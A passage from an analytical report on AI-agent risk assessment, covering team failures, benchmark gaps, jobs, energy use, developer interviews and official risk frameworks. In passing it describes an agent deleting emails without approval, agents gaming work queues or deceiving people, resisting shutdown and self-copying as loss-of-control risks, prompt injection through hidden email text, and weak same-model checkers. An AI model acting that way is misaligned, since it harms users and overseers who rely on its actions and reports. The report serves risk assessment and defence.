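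Even when each agent chooses sensibly, a group can do badly if its members choose alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services, one able to complete six jobs and the other two. If each agent independently has a 75% chance of picking the larger service, the expected number of completed jobs is about 7.4. If all nine make the same choice, with the same 75% chance of picking the larger service, the expected number is 5. In the experiment, the agents in a group received either one shared random number or different ones. For two models, this barely changed how often agents chose each service, but it markedly changed the group results. The ten employers who rejected the same applicants had a similar problem.

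### Old problems, and who can test for them

Many of these risks also occur in human teams. A summary that omits a warning, for example, resembles a poor handover between hospital shifts. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a 1968 study of bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present, and research on the decisions that led to the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Hammond and colleagues say that their seven factors are not specific to AI.

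These risks are therefore new compared with those of a model alone, and often with those of a single agent, but it is doubtful that they are new compared with those of a human team. None of these experiments included human teams, so they cannot show whether agents share responsibility worse than people do. Remedies used in human teams are still useful candidates for agents, provided someone tests them. Putting one agent in charge of safety worked well for the sepsis teams, but peer review, an equally familiar remedy, did not.

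If these risks come largely from how the system is organised, the company that trains a model cannot assess them alone. It can test whether its model keeps instructions when summarising, but a scaffold may use a different prompt or a cheaper model to write the summary. The scaffold's maker can test that setup. Only the shop using the agents knows that it has paired a refund agent with another supplier's fraud checker, and which of them, if either, must stop a doubtful payment.

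The shop can test part of this cheaply by telling the agent to pay nothing without approval, giving it enough old claims to trigger several compactions, and checking whether it still waits for approval. Testing a team costs more. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that running 74 of their scenarios once with Opus 5 teams takes about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per scenario.

No one can test every encounter with customers' agents in advance, because those agents may run on any model and arrive without warning. Hammond and colleagues suggest that developers may need to test their agents together. They note that commercial secrecy could make this difficult and that governments could help through their AI safety institutes. Responsibility after an accident is also unclear. If neither the user nor the developer could reasonably have expected the harm, the law may hold neither liable. If several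 agents were involved, a court would also have to divide the blame.

### How little the benchmarks cover

Published benchmarks rarely test for these risks. Shahriar and colleagues surveyed agent security research and found that, of 25 benchmark papers, 14 covered attacks through tool responses, nine covered attacks through the user's request, one covered persistent memory, and none covered messages between agents. Part of the reason is that many benchmarks reset the agent after every task, which erases any false note from its memory before it can affect a later task.

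Li and colleagues covered a wider set of 40 agent-safety benchmarks and reached much higher counts, with seven mainly about memory and nine about groups of agents. The counts differ partly because the two surveys use different definitions of a benchmark. For example, Li and colleagues count MINJA and AgentPoison as memory benchmarks, while Shahriar and colleagues treat them as attacks whose inventors had to build their own tests.

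The higher counts are not very reassuring either. All nine group benchmarks used artificial environments with a limited set of tools, and the six on memory all concerned attacks. When Li and colleagues finished searching in March 2026, a month after Yue's agent deleted her emails, they had found no benchmark for safety instructions lost in compaction or for errors that cascade between agents. Wang and colleagues have since released a test for lost safety instructions. Paliskara and colleagues have prepared one for agents that share resources, but it does not cover false notes that resurface in a later session.

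## Evidence on jobs, human agency and other societal harms, 2025 to 2026

Societal harms are even harder to test for than lapses in memory or teamwork, because they build up over years and across many organisations. IBM nevertheless labelled all four of its societal entries (jobs, human agency, human dignity and the environment) as amplified by agents. Evidence for that label would have to show that these harms grow when people use agents instead of the same models in a chat window.

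### Jobs

A chatbot can draft a reply to a customer, but a person still has to find the order and issue the refund. An agent can do all three, and IBM has raised the concern that employers might therefore eliminate the job rather than use AI to speed up the work.

The best measure of what agents can do is *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard in 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

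The top score therefore rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. The effect on freelancers depends partly on the cost of checking the agent's work. In a hypothetical example, a freelancer charges $200 for a project, an agent's attempt costs $10, and the client spends $40 worth of time judging the result. A client who tries the agent first and hires the freelancer if it fails spends $245 on average at a success rate of 2.5%, but about $167 at 41.3%. The client breaks even at 25%, so this freelancer would lose no work if the rate rose from 2.5% to 20%, but could lose work if it rose above 25%. If checking cost $100, hiring the freelancer directly would be cheaper even at 41.3%.

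The index tests only agents, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from better models and how much from the scaffold. A chatbot built on Claude Fable 5.2 might also threaten some of these jobs.

There may soon be enough hardware for AI agents to displace workers on a large scale. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimated that chips made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Li and Bye based this on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, and warned that slow data-centre construction could delay the hardware. At that scale, agents could easily work more hours than all US knowledge workers do today. But they could spend those hours on tasks that nobody would have paid a person to do, which would not displace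 workers.

Measuring actual displacement requires labour-market data. Many economists use exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do, and check whether employment has fallen more in more exposed occupations. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a paper about what these scores measure and miss, cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analysis that compared occupations to examine whether AI was contributing to unemployment. The bank published the analysis in August 2025, two months before the first Remote Labor Index results, so it cannot include the effects of the much stronger agents that followed.

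These comparisons have two other weaknesses. Exposed occupations such as programming may have lost jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher interest rates or too much hiring a few years earlier. And a score for exposure to AI in general does not separate the effects of agents from those of chatbots. To separate them, researchers could compare employment, hours and pay over time at similar employers, some of which adopted agents while others kept using only chatbots. In the shop's case, they could see whether the clerk lost hours when the refund agent replaced the drafting assistant, and whether the clerk found other work.

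IBM's label for the jobs risk is therefore still a forecast. IBM reasons that agents can do more of the work, so employers will need fewer people. There is strong evidence for the first claim but much less for the second.

### Energy and emissions

IBM expects agents to use more computing power because they take on complex tasks and sometimes repeat actions needlessly. This is the only societal entry for which researchers have run paired tests.

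Astekin, Tun and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Sustainable Agents*, tested six open-weight models on five kinds of software task, first with a single query and then in progressively larger agent set-ups. Teams of four agents used an average of 6.36 times as much energy as the single query and took about six times as long. Yet the single query had the highest average accuracy on four of the five tasks. Teams scored higher at finding security flaws (55.4% against 49.7%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

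These models were small, with 4 to 20 billion parameters, and were given tasks that a user could attempt with a single query. Many agents do jobs that would take a chatbot user dozens of queries, and the increase for those jobs could be more or less than sixfold.

In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the energy used in longer tasks. They ran one model, Qwen3.8-27B, on a single server and recorded the whole machine's power draw. Measuring only the graphics processors, as many studies do, would have missed 41% to 45% of the energy. The token count for the coding task below is calculated from their two energy figures.

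| Work | Output tokens per task | Energy per token | Energy per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problem (MATH-500) | 1,800 | 29.8 J | 53.6 kJ |
| Harder maths problem (AIME) | 10,506 | 29.8 J | 313.2 kJ |
| Coding task done by an agent | about 51,000 | 58.4 J | 2,989 kJ |

The coding task took about 0.83 kilowatt-hours, 56 times as much energy as the easier maths problem. Most of the increase came from the agent producing about 28 times as many tokens. Each token also took twice as much energy, because the model had to process a growing record at every turn and the server kept drawing power while the agent waited for its tools.

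Luo and colleagues also report that the agent used 63 times as much energy per token as a busy chat service on the same server. Much of this gap arises because the busy service shared the server's power among many simultaneous requests, while the agent had the server to itself. The maths problems, run one at a time without an agent, used 32 times as much energy per token as the busy service. A shop that rented its refund agent from a large provider would probably share the hardware with other customers and use much less energy.

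Reasoning increases energy use even without an agent. According to *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), problem-solving responses used 25 times as much energy on average as ordinary conversation. If the shop's drafting assistant already reasons at length before it answers, replacing it with an agent will increase energy use less than if it replies immediately.

Energy per token can also be a misleading measure for developers who want to cut an agent's energy use. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) compared versions of two models that stored their numbers at 4-bit and 8-bit precision. The 4-bit versions generally used less energy per token, but they sometimes needed so many more tokens that they used up to 3.5 times as much energy per completed task. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a literature review,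 suggests energy per successful task as a better measure for agents and describes their energy consumption as "largely unexplored".

Two trends are pushing AI's global energy use in opposite directions. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. It also estimates that newer uses, including video generation, reasoning and agents, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. If the tenfold fall continued, a task that uses 500 times as much energy as a text query today would reach that query's current level in less than three years, but by then people might be running far more agents on much longer tasks.

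The agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects that data centres' electricity use will double to about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. The 70% rise in emissions is smaller than the rise in electricity use, which implies that each unit of electricity will produce about 15% less carbon dioxide. By 2030, natural gas should supply around 60% of data centres' electricity in the United States, while renewables should supply around 70% in the European Union.

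These totals include chatbots, video, model training and computing unrelated to AI. The IEA notes that no comprehensive statistics exist on how often and how intensively people use AI, so nobody can yet work out the agents' share.

Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, estimates how much agent work the world's AI chips could do. It estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. The estimate doesn't measure how much people actually used the chips for agents, and electricity use need not grow at the same rate.

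So "amplified" is a measured result for an agent's energy use per task, at least in these set-ups. For the environment as a whole it remains a projection, because the total effect depends on how many tasks people give to agents and what they would have done otherwise.

### What developers worry about

The other entries concern people who use agents or work beside them. Developers' choices about approvals, explanations and permissions influence these harms. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers, each from a different product team and with experience reducing an agent's risks.

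Each developer first chose, from eight principles such as fairness and accountability, the three that seemed most concerning for their product. They then rated the agent risks that IBM's AI Risk Atlas lists under those three. For the interview, the researchers randomly picked five of the risks that the developer had rated as relevant. The developer ranked these five and mapped the causes, consequences and controls for one risk.

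The researchers used the Atlas as a baseline for sorting the concerns that came up, and found ten.

| Risk | Developers who raised it | In the Atlas? |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate results | 19 | Yes |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 | Yes |
| Leaking personal information or intellectual property | 14 | Yes |
| Attacks on the agent's tools and data, or damage to them | 10 | Yes |
| Breaking the agent's own policies | 8 | Not fully |
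| Results that are hard to reproduce | 8 | Yes |
| Unclear responsibility for actions | 8 | Yes |
| Compounding errors | 7 | Not fully |
| Compounding latency | 4 | Not fully |
| Unauthorised use | 3 | Yes |

For the first of the three gaps, the developers meant an agent that breaks the written rules its developers gave it, such as limits on who may see which data. The Atlas's entry on misaligned actions mentions policies but is less specific. The other two gaps are compounding errors, which build up across an agent's components, and compounding latency, the waiting time that each component adds. An ethics board could easily overlook latency, but someone with a customer waiting would probably notice it.

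None of the ten is among IBM's four societal entries. All four came under the principle of human, social and environmental wellbeing, which three of the 35 developers chose. About 13 would have chosen it if they had picked principles at random.

Only three of the 35 developers chose the principle. The other 32 never had the chance to rank jobs or the environment, so we can't tell from the ranking exercise where they would have put them. Among the three who did choose it, a developer of a healthcare agent ranked human agency first of five, and a developer of a government agent ranked it third. Only a developer of a customer support agent ranked the effect on jobs, putting it fourth. The environment came last in two rankings and fourth in one.

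Lee and colleagues attribute the developers' priorities to an implicit model of business success. Developers ranked a risk higher if it would make the agent do its task badly (14 of 35), put users off (13), cause failures in live use (12) or break the law (11). Job losses at a client's company have none of these effects, and the product team's tests would not detect them.

Twenty-two developers said that reducing risks took extra engineering work, 12 said that safeguards could make the agent perform worse, and nine lacked time. Fifteen described risks in components that another team had built or that seemed to be somebody else's responsibility. One called himself "the tech guy" and left the rest to the organisation.

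This division of labour is partly sensible, because a developer can fix a faulty tool call but can do little about unemployment. It becomes a problem if nobody else addresses the societal risks, and Lee and colleagues argue that these had few "organizational entry points". Regulation seems to provide one, because a legal duty turns a harm to outsiders into a risk for the product.

The researchers also say that developers paid little attention to users' privacy, although leaking personal information or intellectual property was the third most common concern in their own count. Developers may have been thinking mainly about their company's and clients' confidential data, and less about what an agent learns about the person using it.

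The sample came from one company, which limits how far these results apply. IBM sells mostly to other businesses, and a company that makes AI companions might worry much more about emotional dependence. The interviewees had all worked on reducing risks, so they were probably more aware of them than most developers. They also chose from a list based on their employer's taxonomy, and the three people who coded the interviews worked for IBM at the time, although outside researchers took part in the analysis. The counts show how many people brought up a subject in an open conversation, not how many would have agreed that it mattered.

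### Human agency and reliance

IBM warns that handing decisions to agents may leave people with less freedom and a less meaningful role in their work, but it cites no incidents or measurements.

Reliance is narrower and easier to test. An accurate agent may get less scrutiny than a poor one, for the reason Weidinger and colleagues gave about chatbots in 2021. Suppose the shop's manager checks 50 items a day. If one draft in 20 contains a mistake, the manager finds two or three a day and keeps looking. If the refund agent makes a mistake in one payment out of 500, the manager sees one every ten working days and may stop reading carefully. A bad draft can also wait to be corrected, whereas a mistaken payment that the manager misses has already left the shop's account.

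The most direct evidence that this happens with agents is the approval fatigue that Microsoft's red team found, though the team did not compare agents with chatbots. Lee and colleagues' interviews suggest that developers pay more attention to the opposite problem. Many worried that users would distrust the agent and stop using it. Only two included over- or under-reliance in their rankings, and both put it last of five. Thirteen developers had added sources, explanations or records of the agent's steps, partly to help users judge its work. Interviews with developers cannot show whether users read these additions or simply trust the agent more because they exist.

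A controlled experiment could test whether agents amplify over-reliance and loss of skill. Researchers could randomly assign clerks to settle claims alone, with a drafting assistant, or as supervisors of an agent, and plant the same mistakes in all three groups' work. The share of mistakes the clerks caught would measure over-reliance. The researchers could then take the AI away for a day to see whether the clerks had lost the ability to judge claims themselves. If the agent's supervisors did worse than the assistant's users, that would be evidence of amplification.

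Agency in the wider sense would still be hard to score, because people do not always lose control when they hand over a task. If an AI agent takes over routine refund claims, the owner who sets the refund policy may have more time for decisions that matter, while the clerk who used to make exceptions for customers in difficulty loses a real choice. A single "human agency" label covers both people, even though the agent could affect them in opposite directions.

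For now, IBM's label is a presumption for human agency. For reliance it is a plausible hypothesis with some support from Microsoft's tests.

### Human dignity

According to IBM, workers' dignity suffers when they believe that agents do their job better than they do, so the harm could occur even if the agent were worse at the job. A chatbot could have the same effect on someone whose job is mostly writing. An agent might affect more people because it can imitate more of a job, but that claim also needs evidence.

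Lee and colleagues' interviews provide almost no evidence on this entry, since none of the final rankings included it. They still suggest another way agents might affect dignity. One developer thought an office worker would be to blame if the agent worked badly, because the agent was only a tool. Another didn't want companies to fire employees over an agent's mistakes. A clerk held responsible for the refund agent's payments could feel devalued even while believing they would have done the job better.

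The effect could also be positive if the agent took over tedious claims and left the clerk with the interesting ones. Researchers could find out which effect is larger by surveying the same workers before and after their employer introduces an agent, and comparing them with similar workers whose employer does not. Of the four societal entries, this one has the least evidence for its label.

### Many services that share a model

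The Stanford report of 2021 warned that services sharing a model could fail in the same way, and IBM later labelled this risk as amplified by agents. Agents could worsen it by removing the staff who used to check the model's output before it took effect. For example, if 100 shops use drafting assistants built on a model that misreads a date format, a clerk at each shop has a chance to notice the error, whereas refund agents built on the same model may send out wrong payments at all 100 shops on the same morning.

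The same pattern would hold if the model became unavailable. A shop that used it to draft replies could go back to writing its own, but a shop that no longer employed a clerk might have nobody who knew how to settle a claim.

A shared model can also weaken the safeguards inside one product. Of the 35 developers in Lee and colleagues' study, 14 checked their agents' actions, in some cases with a second agent or model, and 17 worried that controls could be inconsistent, often because they ran on language models. Using the same model for the agent and its checker may add to the problem. If the refund agent got 2% of payments wrong, a checker that missed one error in ten would let through two wrong payments per 1,000. A checker that ran on the same model and shared most of the agent's blind spots might miss eight errors in ten and let through 16.

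But a scaffold may also make systems less alike. Two agents built on the same model can have different tools, records and rules, and so make different mistakes. Testing each agent alone would not be enough to tell, as the experiment with nine agents and two services showed.

Direct evidence would come from giving the same cases to agents at many companies and counting how often they fail together. Repeating the test with chatbots built on the same models would show whether the agents' scaffold makes joint failures more or less common. No single company could do this, because it sees only its own cases, but a model provider, a payment network or a regulator might be able to.

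## How official and industry guidance lists agent risks, 2025 to 2026

Few organisations will run experiments before they adopt an agent. Most will check it against a list from a government agency, a standards body or an industry group, and may never look for a risk that the list omits. Lists written in 2025 and 2026 follow two main designs. Some add a supplement on agents to an existing list for AI models. Others are new lists, organised by the parts of an agent or by what it can do.

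A supplement saves work because, if the shop assessed its drafting assistant in 2024, it can keep the same headings and its finding on copyright, and concentrate on what the agent changes. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that a framework for agents should fit established risk standards and extend them to autonomous behaviour. It also warns against judging only a system's outputs, because assessors need to see how an agent plans, picks tools and updates its internal state over many steps. The main danger of a supplement is that each addition has to go under an old heading, and some failures fit under none of them because they come from two parts of the system working together.

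A fresh list starts from the system itself, so the people writing it can look for such failures directly. But the shop would have to repeat much of its earlier assessment, and the new list could leave out older entries.

### Berkeley's supplement to the NIST framework

NIST's voluntary 2023 risk framework does not define agentic AI separately, so agents fall under its general definition of an AI system (*Mind The Gap: How The Technical Mechanism Of Agentic AI Outpace Global Legal Frameworks*, 2026). Researchers at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, have written more specific guidance. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) covered general-purpose models in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, and Madkour, Newman and colleagues published a profile for agents in February 2026.

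The agent profile keeps the four functions of NIST's framework: govern (assign responsibilities), map (identify risks), measure and manage. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that the map function has seven categories of risk.

| Category | What agents add |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Feedback loops that strengthen bias; unequal access to good agents |
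| Privacy and security | Leaks from memory; activity logs that amount to surveillance; attacks that spread between agents |
| Misinformation | Other agents reuse a false output as if it were true |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Agents carry out several stages of a cyber or biological attack |
| Human-computer interaction | Less oversight; users find it harder to understand or contest what the agent does |
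| Loss of control | Agents act faster than people can respond, resist shutdown, copy themselves or modify themselves |

Four of these headings closely follow the 2021 list by Weidinger and colleagues, and most of the additions under them are amplified forms of old risks. The exception is loss of control, which was not a category in the 2021 list and now receives the longest advice in the profile.

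The profile also addresses the usual weakness of a supplement by stating that an agent's risk is more than the sum of the risks of its functions, and that an agent that seems safe alone may do harm in a group. It recommends that assessors compare a team of agents with single agents working on parts of the same task and, where figures exist, with people doing similar work. The experiments on agent teams did not include a human comparison.

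*Governance by Design* (2026) calls the profile the most comprehensive risk taxonomy available for agents, but criticises it for inheriting NIST's focus on the individual organisation. That would matter when customers send their own agents to the shop, because no single organisation then controls the whole system. Madkour and colleagues acknowledge that many existing frameworks concentrate on the model, and that although most of the frameworks' advice still applies to agents, it may not cover tool access or communication between agents. They also expect managing agent risks to take more resources than managing those of general-purpose models, which will be hard for a small shop.

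### Lists built from an agent's powers

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, proposed the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The framework looks for risks in three places:

- components: the model, its instructions, its tools and its memory
- design: how the agents are connected, what each may access, and how people monitor them
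- capabilities: 13 kinds of action that the system can take by itself, such as running code or making payments

Several search tools give an agent much the same capability, while a single code-management tool may give it many. Listing capabilities rather than tools therefore saves developers from writing a separate set of rules for every product.

Each risk in the framework needs a source, a way of failing and a resulting hazard. The failure may be the agent's own error, manipulation by an outsider or a tool malfunction. For the refund agent, one risk might be that a customer's email tricks it into paying a false claim. The source is the agent's ability to make transactions, the failure is manipulation by an outsider, and the hazard is fraud.

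Twenty possible sources, three ways of failing and nine hazards make 540 combinations. Khoo and colleagues warn that many of these make no sense, and suggest keeping only risks that research or real cases support. This keeps the list manageable, but an organisation that followed the rule strictly would leave out a new kind of failure until research or a real case had shown it.

The organisation then scores the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 5 and ignores those below a threshold. In one worked example, a research agent that searches the web starts with 38 risks and ends with 10, which require 17 safeguards. A coding agent starts with 48 and ends with 25. The difference is partly due to the threshold, which was a likelihood score of 4 for the research agent and 3 for the coding agent.

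Judging from the paper, the coding agent seems to have twice as many capability risks as the research agent. If so, the coding agent has 20 and the research agent has 10, and the other 28 risks come from components and design. Most of the research agent's starting list would then apply to the coding agent too. This partly answers the objection that writing a new list for each agent repeats work, though the saving begins only with an organisation's second agent.

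The framework handles combinations of capabilities less well. Suppose the refund agent can edit customer records and pay refunds. Each capability looks acceptable on its own, but together they let an attacker change a customer's bank details and then collect the customer's refund. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge such "combinatorial risks", but treat them as part of the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its safeguards. The shop could look for them earlier by checking pairs of capabilities. An agent with six capabilities has 15 pairs, few enough to check by hand, but an agent with all 13 would have 78 pairs and 286 groups of three.

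*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses the same abbreviation for a different scheme. It scores an agent as low, medium or high on 12 properties, including autonomy, memory and whether its actions can be undone. A single high score puts the agent in the high-risk tier, so that low scores elsewhere cannot hide a serious danger. The scheme also calculates an average, but by its published rules the highest score sets the tier unless the agent's autonomy level raises it.

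That caution makes the tiers coarse. If the drafting assistant and the refund agent both read regulated personal data, both are high risk, even though only the refund agent can pay out money. A group of agents takes the tier of its riskiest member, so two medium-risk agents always form a medium-risk group. This rule could miss the group failures that Hammond and colleagues describe.

### The allied agencies' five categories

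Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote the best-known official list of agent risks, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It sorts the risks into five categories. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May (CISA, 2026).

| Category | What can go wrong | In the shop |
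|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker takes over its identity | It can open every customer's account |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure from the start | It checks its permissions only when it starts, so it keeps paying after the manager withdraws them |
| Behaviour | The agent finds shortcuts, misreads instructions, deceives people or obeys an attacker | It marks real complaints as duplicates to clear the queue |
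| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | The fraud checker accepts a delivery report that another agent invented |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Three suppliers each hold part of the log |

Unlike Khoo and colleagues, the agencies give interactions their own category. They also warn in their conclusion that the different risks "can interact in unpredictable ways", a line quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals. One of their scenarios closely resembles the shop's situation. An organisation uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and adds a scheduling component from another company without properly checking its access. An attacker takes over the component, exploits permissions that the agent checked only once, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies file this under design and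 configuration, but it also involves excessive privileges and a fault that spreads.

The guidance briefly covers risks that agents inherit from language models before it lists its five categories. The only example there is a phishing email with hidden instructions for an agent that monitors an inbox. Prompt injection appears again under behaviour, and hallucination appears under accountability, where a reader might not look for it. None of the five categories covers copyright, jobs or energy use. That is reasonable in security guidance, but it means a shop could not replace its 2024 list with this one.

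The agencies advise organisations to manage agents within their existing cybersecurity frameworks rather than as a separate discipline, because agents run on ordinary software and networks. They also advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive material. A refund agent with access to the payment system and customers' records would probably not meet that condition.

For more detail on attacks, the agencies refer readers to OWASP, the software security nonprofit. Khoo and colleagues describe OWASP's 2025 list of agent threats as organised by what an attacker can target, including memory, tools, identity and human oversight. OWASP's later Top 10 for Agentic Applications is also a new list. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* matches the Top 10 only to its own categories for agents and security, not to those for bias, privacy or reliability. The Top 10 should therefore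 help the engineer who protects the refund agent more than the manager who has to decide whether it treats customers fairly.

Singapore's guidance is organised around what organisations should do, so it doesn't fit neatly into either design. The country's media and technology regulator announced a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026, and *Governance by Design* notes that it was presented as the first governance framework made specifically for agents. Its measures include limiting an agent's powers in advance and keeping people accountable for the agent. The companion report on agents in the *Singapore Consensus 2026* also sets out principles, including least privilege, traceable identity and auditability. A list of safeguards is easy to act on, and one safeguard can reduce many risks, but the shop would still need a list of risks to see which ones its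 safeguards had missed.

### From one privacy entry to 25

NIST's 2024 list for generative AI had one entry for data privacy. In October 2026 MLCommons, an engineering consortium that develops AI benchmarks, published a draft list of 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents. Rijo (2026), in *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents*, reports that the draft groups the risks into five domains and adds a six-stage method for tracing an incident from its trigger to the resulting harm.

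The consortium's working group argues that the risk has moved "from what a model knows to what it does". Earlier researchers mostly asked whether a model had memorised personal data or revealed it in an answer. An agent can reveal the same data through its tools while its answer looks harmless. For example, the refund agent might send a customer's whole order history to a courier when asking about a missing parcel, and the customer would see only a polite reply.

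The rise from one entry to 25 exaggerates the change. Weidinger and colleagues already had three entries on information hazards in 2021, and Rijo notes that a European Data Protection Board report of April 2025 listed 11 privacy risks for language models. Specialist lists divide a subject more finely than general ones. The 25 entries are also closer to causes than to harms, since many of them could lead to the same harm, a stranger learning something private.

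Finer entries are still useful for testing. Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, illustrates its method with published results for an early version of GPT-4. Testers included an email address in the model's input and counted how often it appeared in the output. The address never appeared when the model had seen no examples of such a leak, but it appeared in 51% of trials after one example and in 84% after three. This test covers only the model's reply, so it would miss the refund agent's message to the courier. An entry for data sent to tools would lead an auditor to check the tool calls as well. MLCommons plans to turn its draft into benchmarks and is aiming for 2027.

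### Where older frameworks have no match

Eticas also compared its categories with 18 laws, standards and taxonomies. Its bias category had a close match in 12 of them. Its agent category had a close match in five, a weaker match in two (the EU's AI Act and NIST's 2023 framework) and no match in the other 11. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* concludes that an audit of an agent against the AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, will be only partial.

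The count does not quite fit the paper's argument that only frameworks from 2025 onwards cover agents directly, because the paper's table also shows a close match with AIR 2024, a list of risks drawn from earlier regulations and company policies. The table shows no match for the MIT repository, although both the repository and Eticas cover multi-agent risks, the former in a subdomain and the latter in a group of entries. Eticas's auditors make these matches by hand and regard them as tentative.

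The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and secure and to have human oversight. An agent that counts as high-risk has to meet those requirements whether or not the Act mentions agents. However, the Act does not describe how agents fail, so an auditor has to work out what "accurate" means for, for example, a sequence of 20 tool calls.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025 to help model developers comply with the Act, goes slightly further. It lists four systemic risks for the most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The list is for models, but developers following the code should also consider the tools a model can use, and test it with scaffolds and tools similar to those they expect in practice. This testing should expose some amplified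 risks before release, but it cannot cover every agent built on the model, because the developer does not know which tools each customer will connect.

### NIST's work on agents in late 2026

NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and published several documents on agents that autumn. The documents use "super intelligence" (SI), apparently as a general name for AI.

The most relevant guidance is *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft taxonomy of attacks that Hamin (2026) published on 9 November. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of a system's life, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) says that the draft focuses on attacks on agents and adds a separate index of them alongside the general one. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December, so the entries may change.

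NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) deals with agents that go wrong without an attacker. It sets out ten voluntary practices, from preparing for an incident to reporting it, for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and says they may also suit organisations that use such agents. It defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's rules or safeguards. This is a considerable change of emphasis for NIST, which had removed misalignment from its 2024 list during drafting.

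By this definition, Summer Yue's agent probably caused a control incident when it deleted emails without approval. A refund agent that paid a claim because of hidden text in an email would not have caused one, because it was following an attacker's instructions. The shop would lose the same money if its agent paid an invalid claim without an attacker's involvement, but it would need a different remedy.

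*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a series of NIST posts on how systems can verify which agent they are dealing with and what it may do. This could help with both old and new entries in the risk lists, since a payment system that recognises the refund agent can apply a lower limit to it than it applies to the manager.

### Who assesses the assembled system

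Three parties could assess the risks that arise only in the assembled system: the company that trained the model, the company that built the agent, and the organisation that uses it. The guidance documents differ in how they divide this work.

Madkour and colleagues make model developers responsible for safe planning and tool use. They say vendors should assess the security of the workflows they sell and disclose the risks. Buyers should write safeguards for agents into their contracts and do their own risk assessments. Vendors must disclose how autonomous the agent is to support those assessments. Users should set clear goals and review requests for approval.

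The last of these duties is the weakest, because of the approval fatigue that Microsoft's testers found. Disclosing an autonomy level is also less useful than it seems, because the scales differ. A level 3 agent is almost fully independent on Shahriar and colleagues' scale, but on the scale that Liu and colleagues adopt, it takes the lead and still consults its user. A contract that gives an autonomy level therefore also needs to describe what the agent may do without approval.

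The allied agencies direct their design advice mainly to agent developers, and their deployment and operation advice to vendors and operators together. They don't treat companies that train the underlying models as a separate audience. They tell organisations to define who is legally accountable and who owns each risk, but leave vendors and operators to decide which of them tests the finished system. If each expects the other to do it, the combined risks may go untested. Lee and colleagues' interviews suggest that such gaps can occur even between teams at one company.

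NIST has not resolved the question either. It held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 and announced the resulting report in November. The announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarification.

A workable rule would require whoever combines parts to assess the combination, and whoever supplied a part to provide the information needed for that assessment. For the shop, the division of responsibilities might look like this.

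| Risk | Who should lead the assessment | What the others must supply |
|---|---|---|
| The model obeys instructions hidden in emails | Model developer | The agent's builder tests its own filters; the shop sets a limit on payments |
| The agent forgets an approval rule when it summarises a long task | Agent builder | The model developer reports how well the model keeps instructions |
| The agent can both change bank details and pay refunds | The shop, if it switched on both powers | The builder lists every power that each tool gives the agent |
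| Another supplier's fraud checker passes on a false warning | The shop | Both suppliers provide test versions that can run together |

If the builder sells the agent with both powers enabled, the builder should do the third assessment, since every customer will have the same combination.

This rule gives the shop some of the hardest work, although it probably has the least expertise and money of the three. Large buyers can demand test results from their suppliers, but a small shop usually has to accept a standard contract. Suppliers could share some of the work by testing common combinations once and publishing the results. The shop would then need to test only what is unusual about its own system, and repeat those tests when something changes. Liu and colleagues recommend a new assessment whenever an agent's abilities, tools or setting change. A supplier can replace the model inside an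 agent without the shop noticing, so the contract should also require the supplier to tell the shop about such changes.
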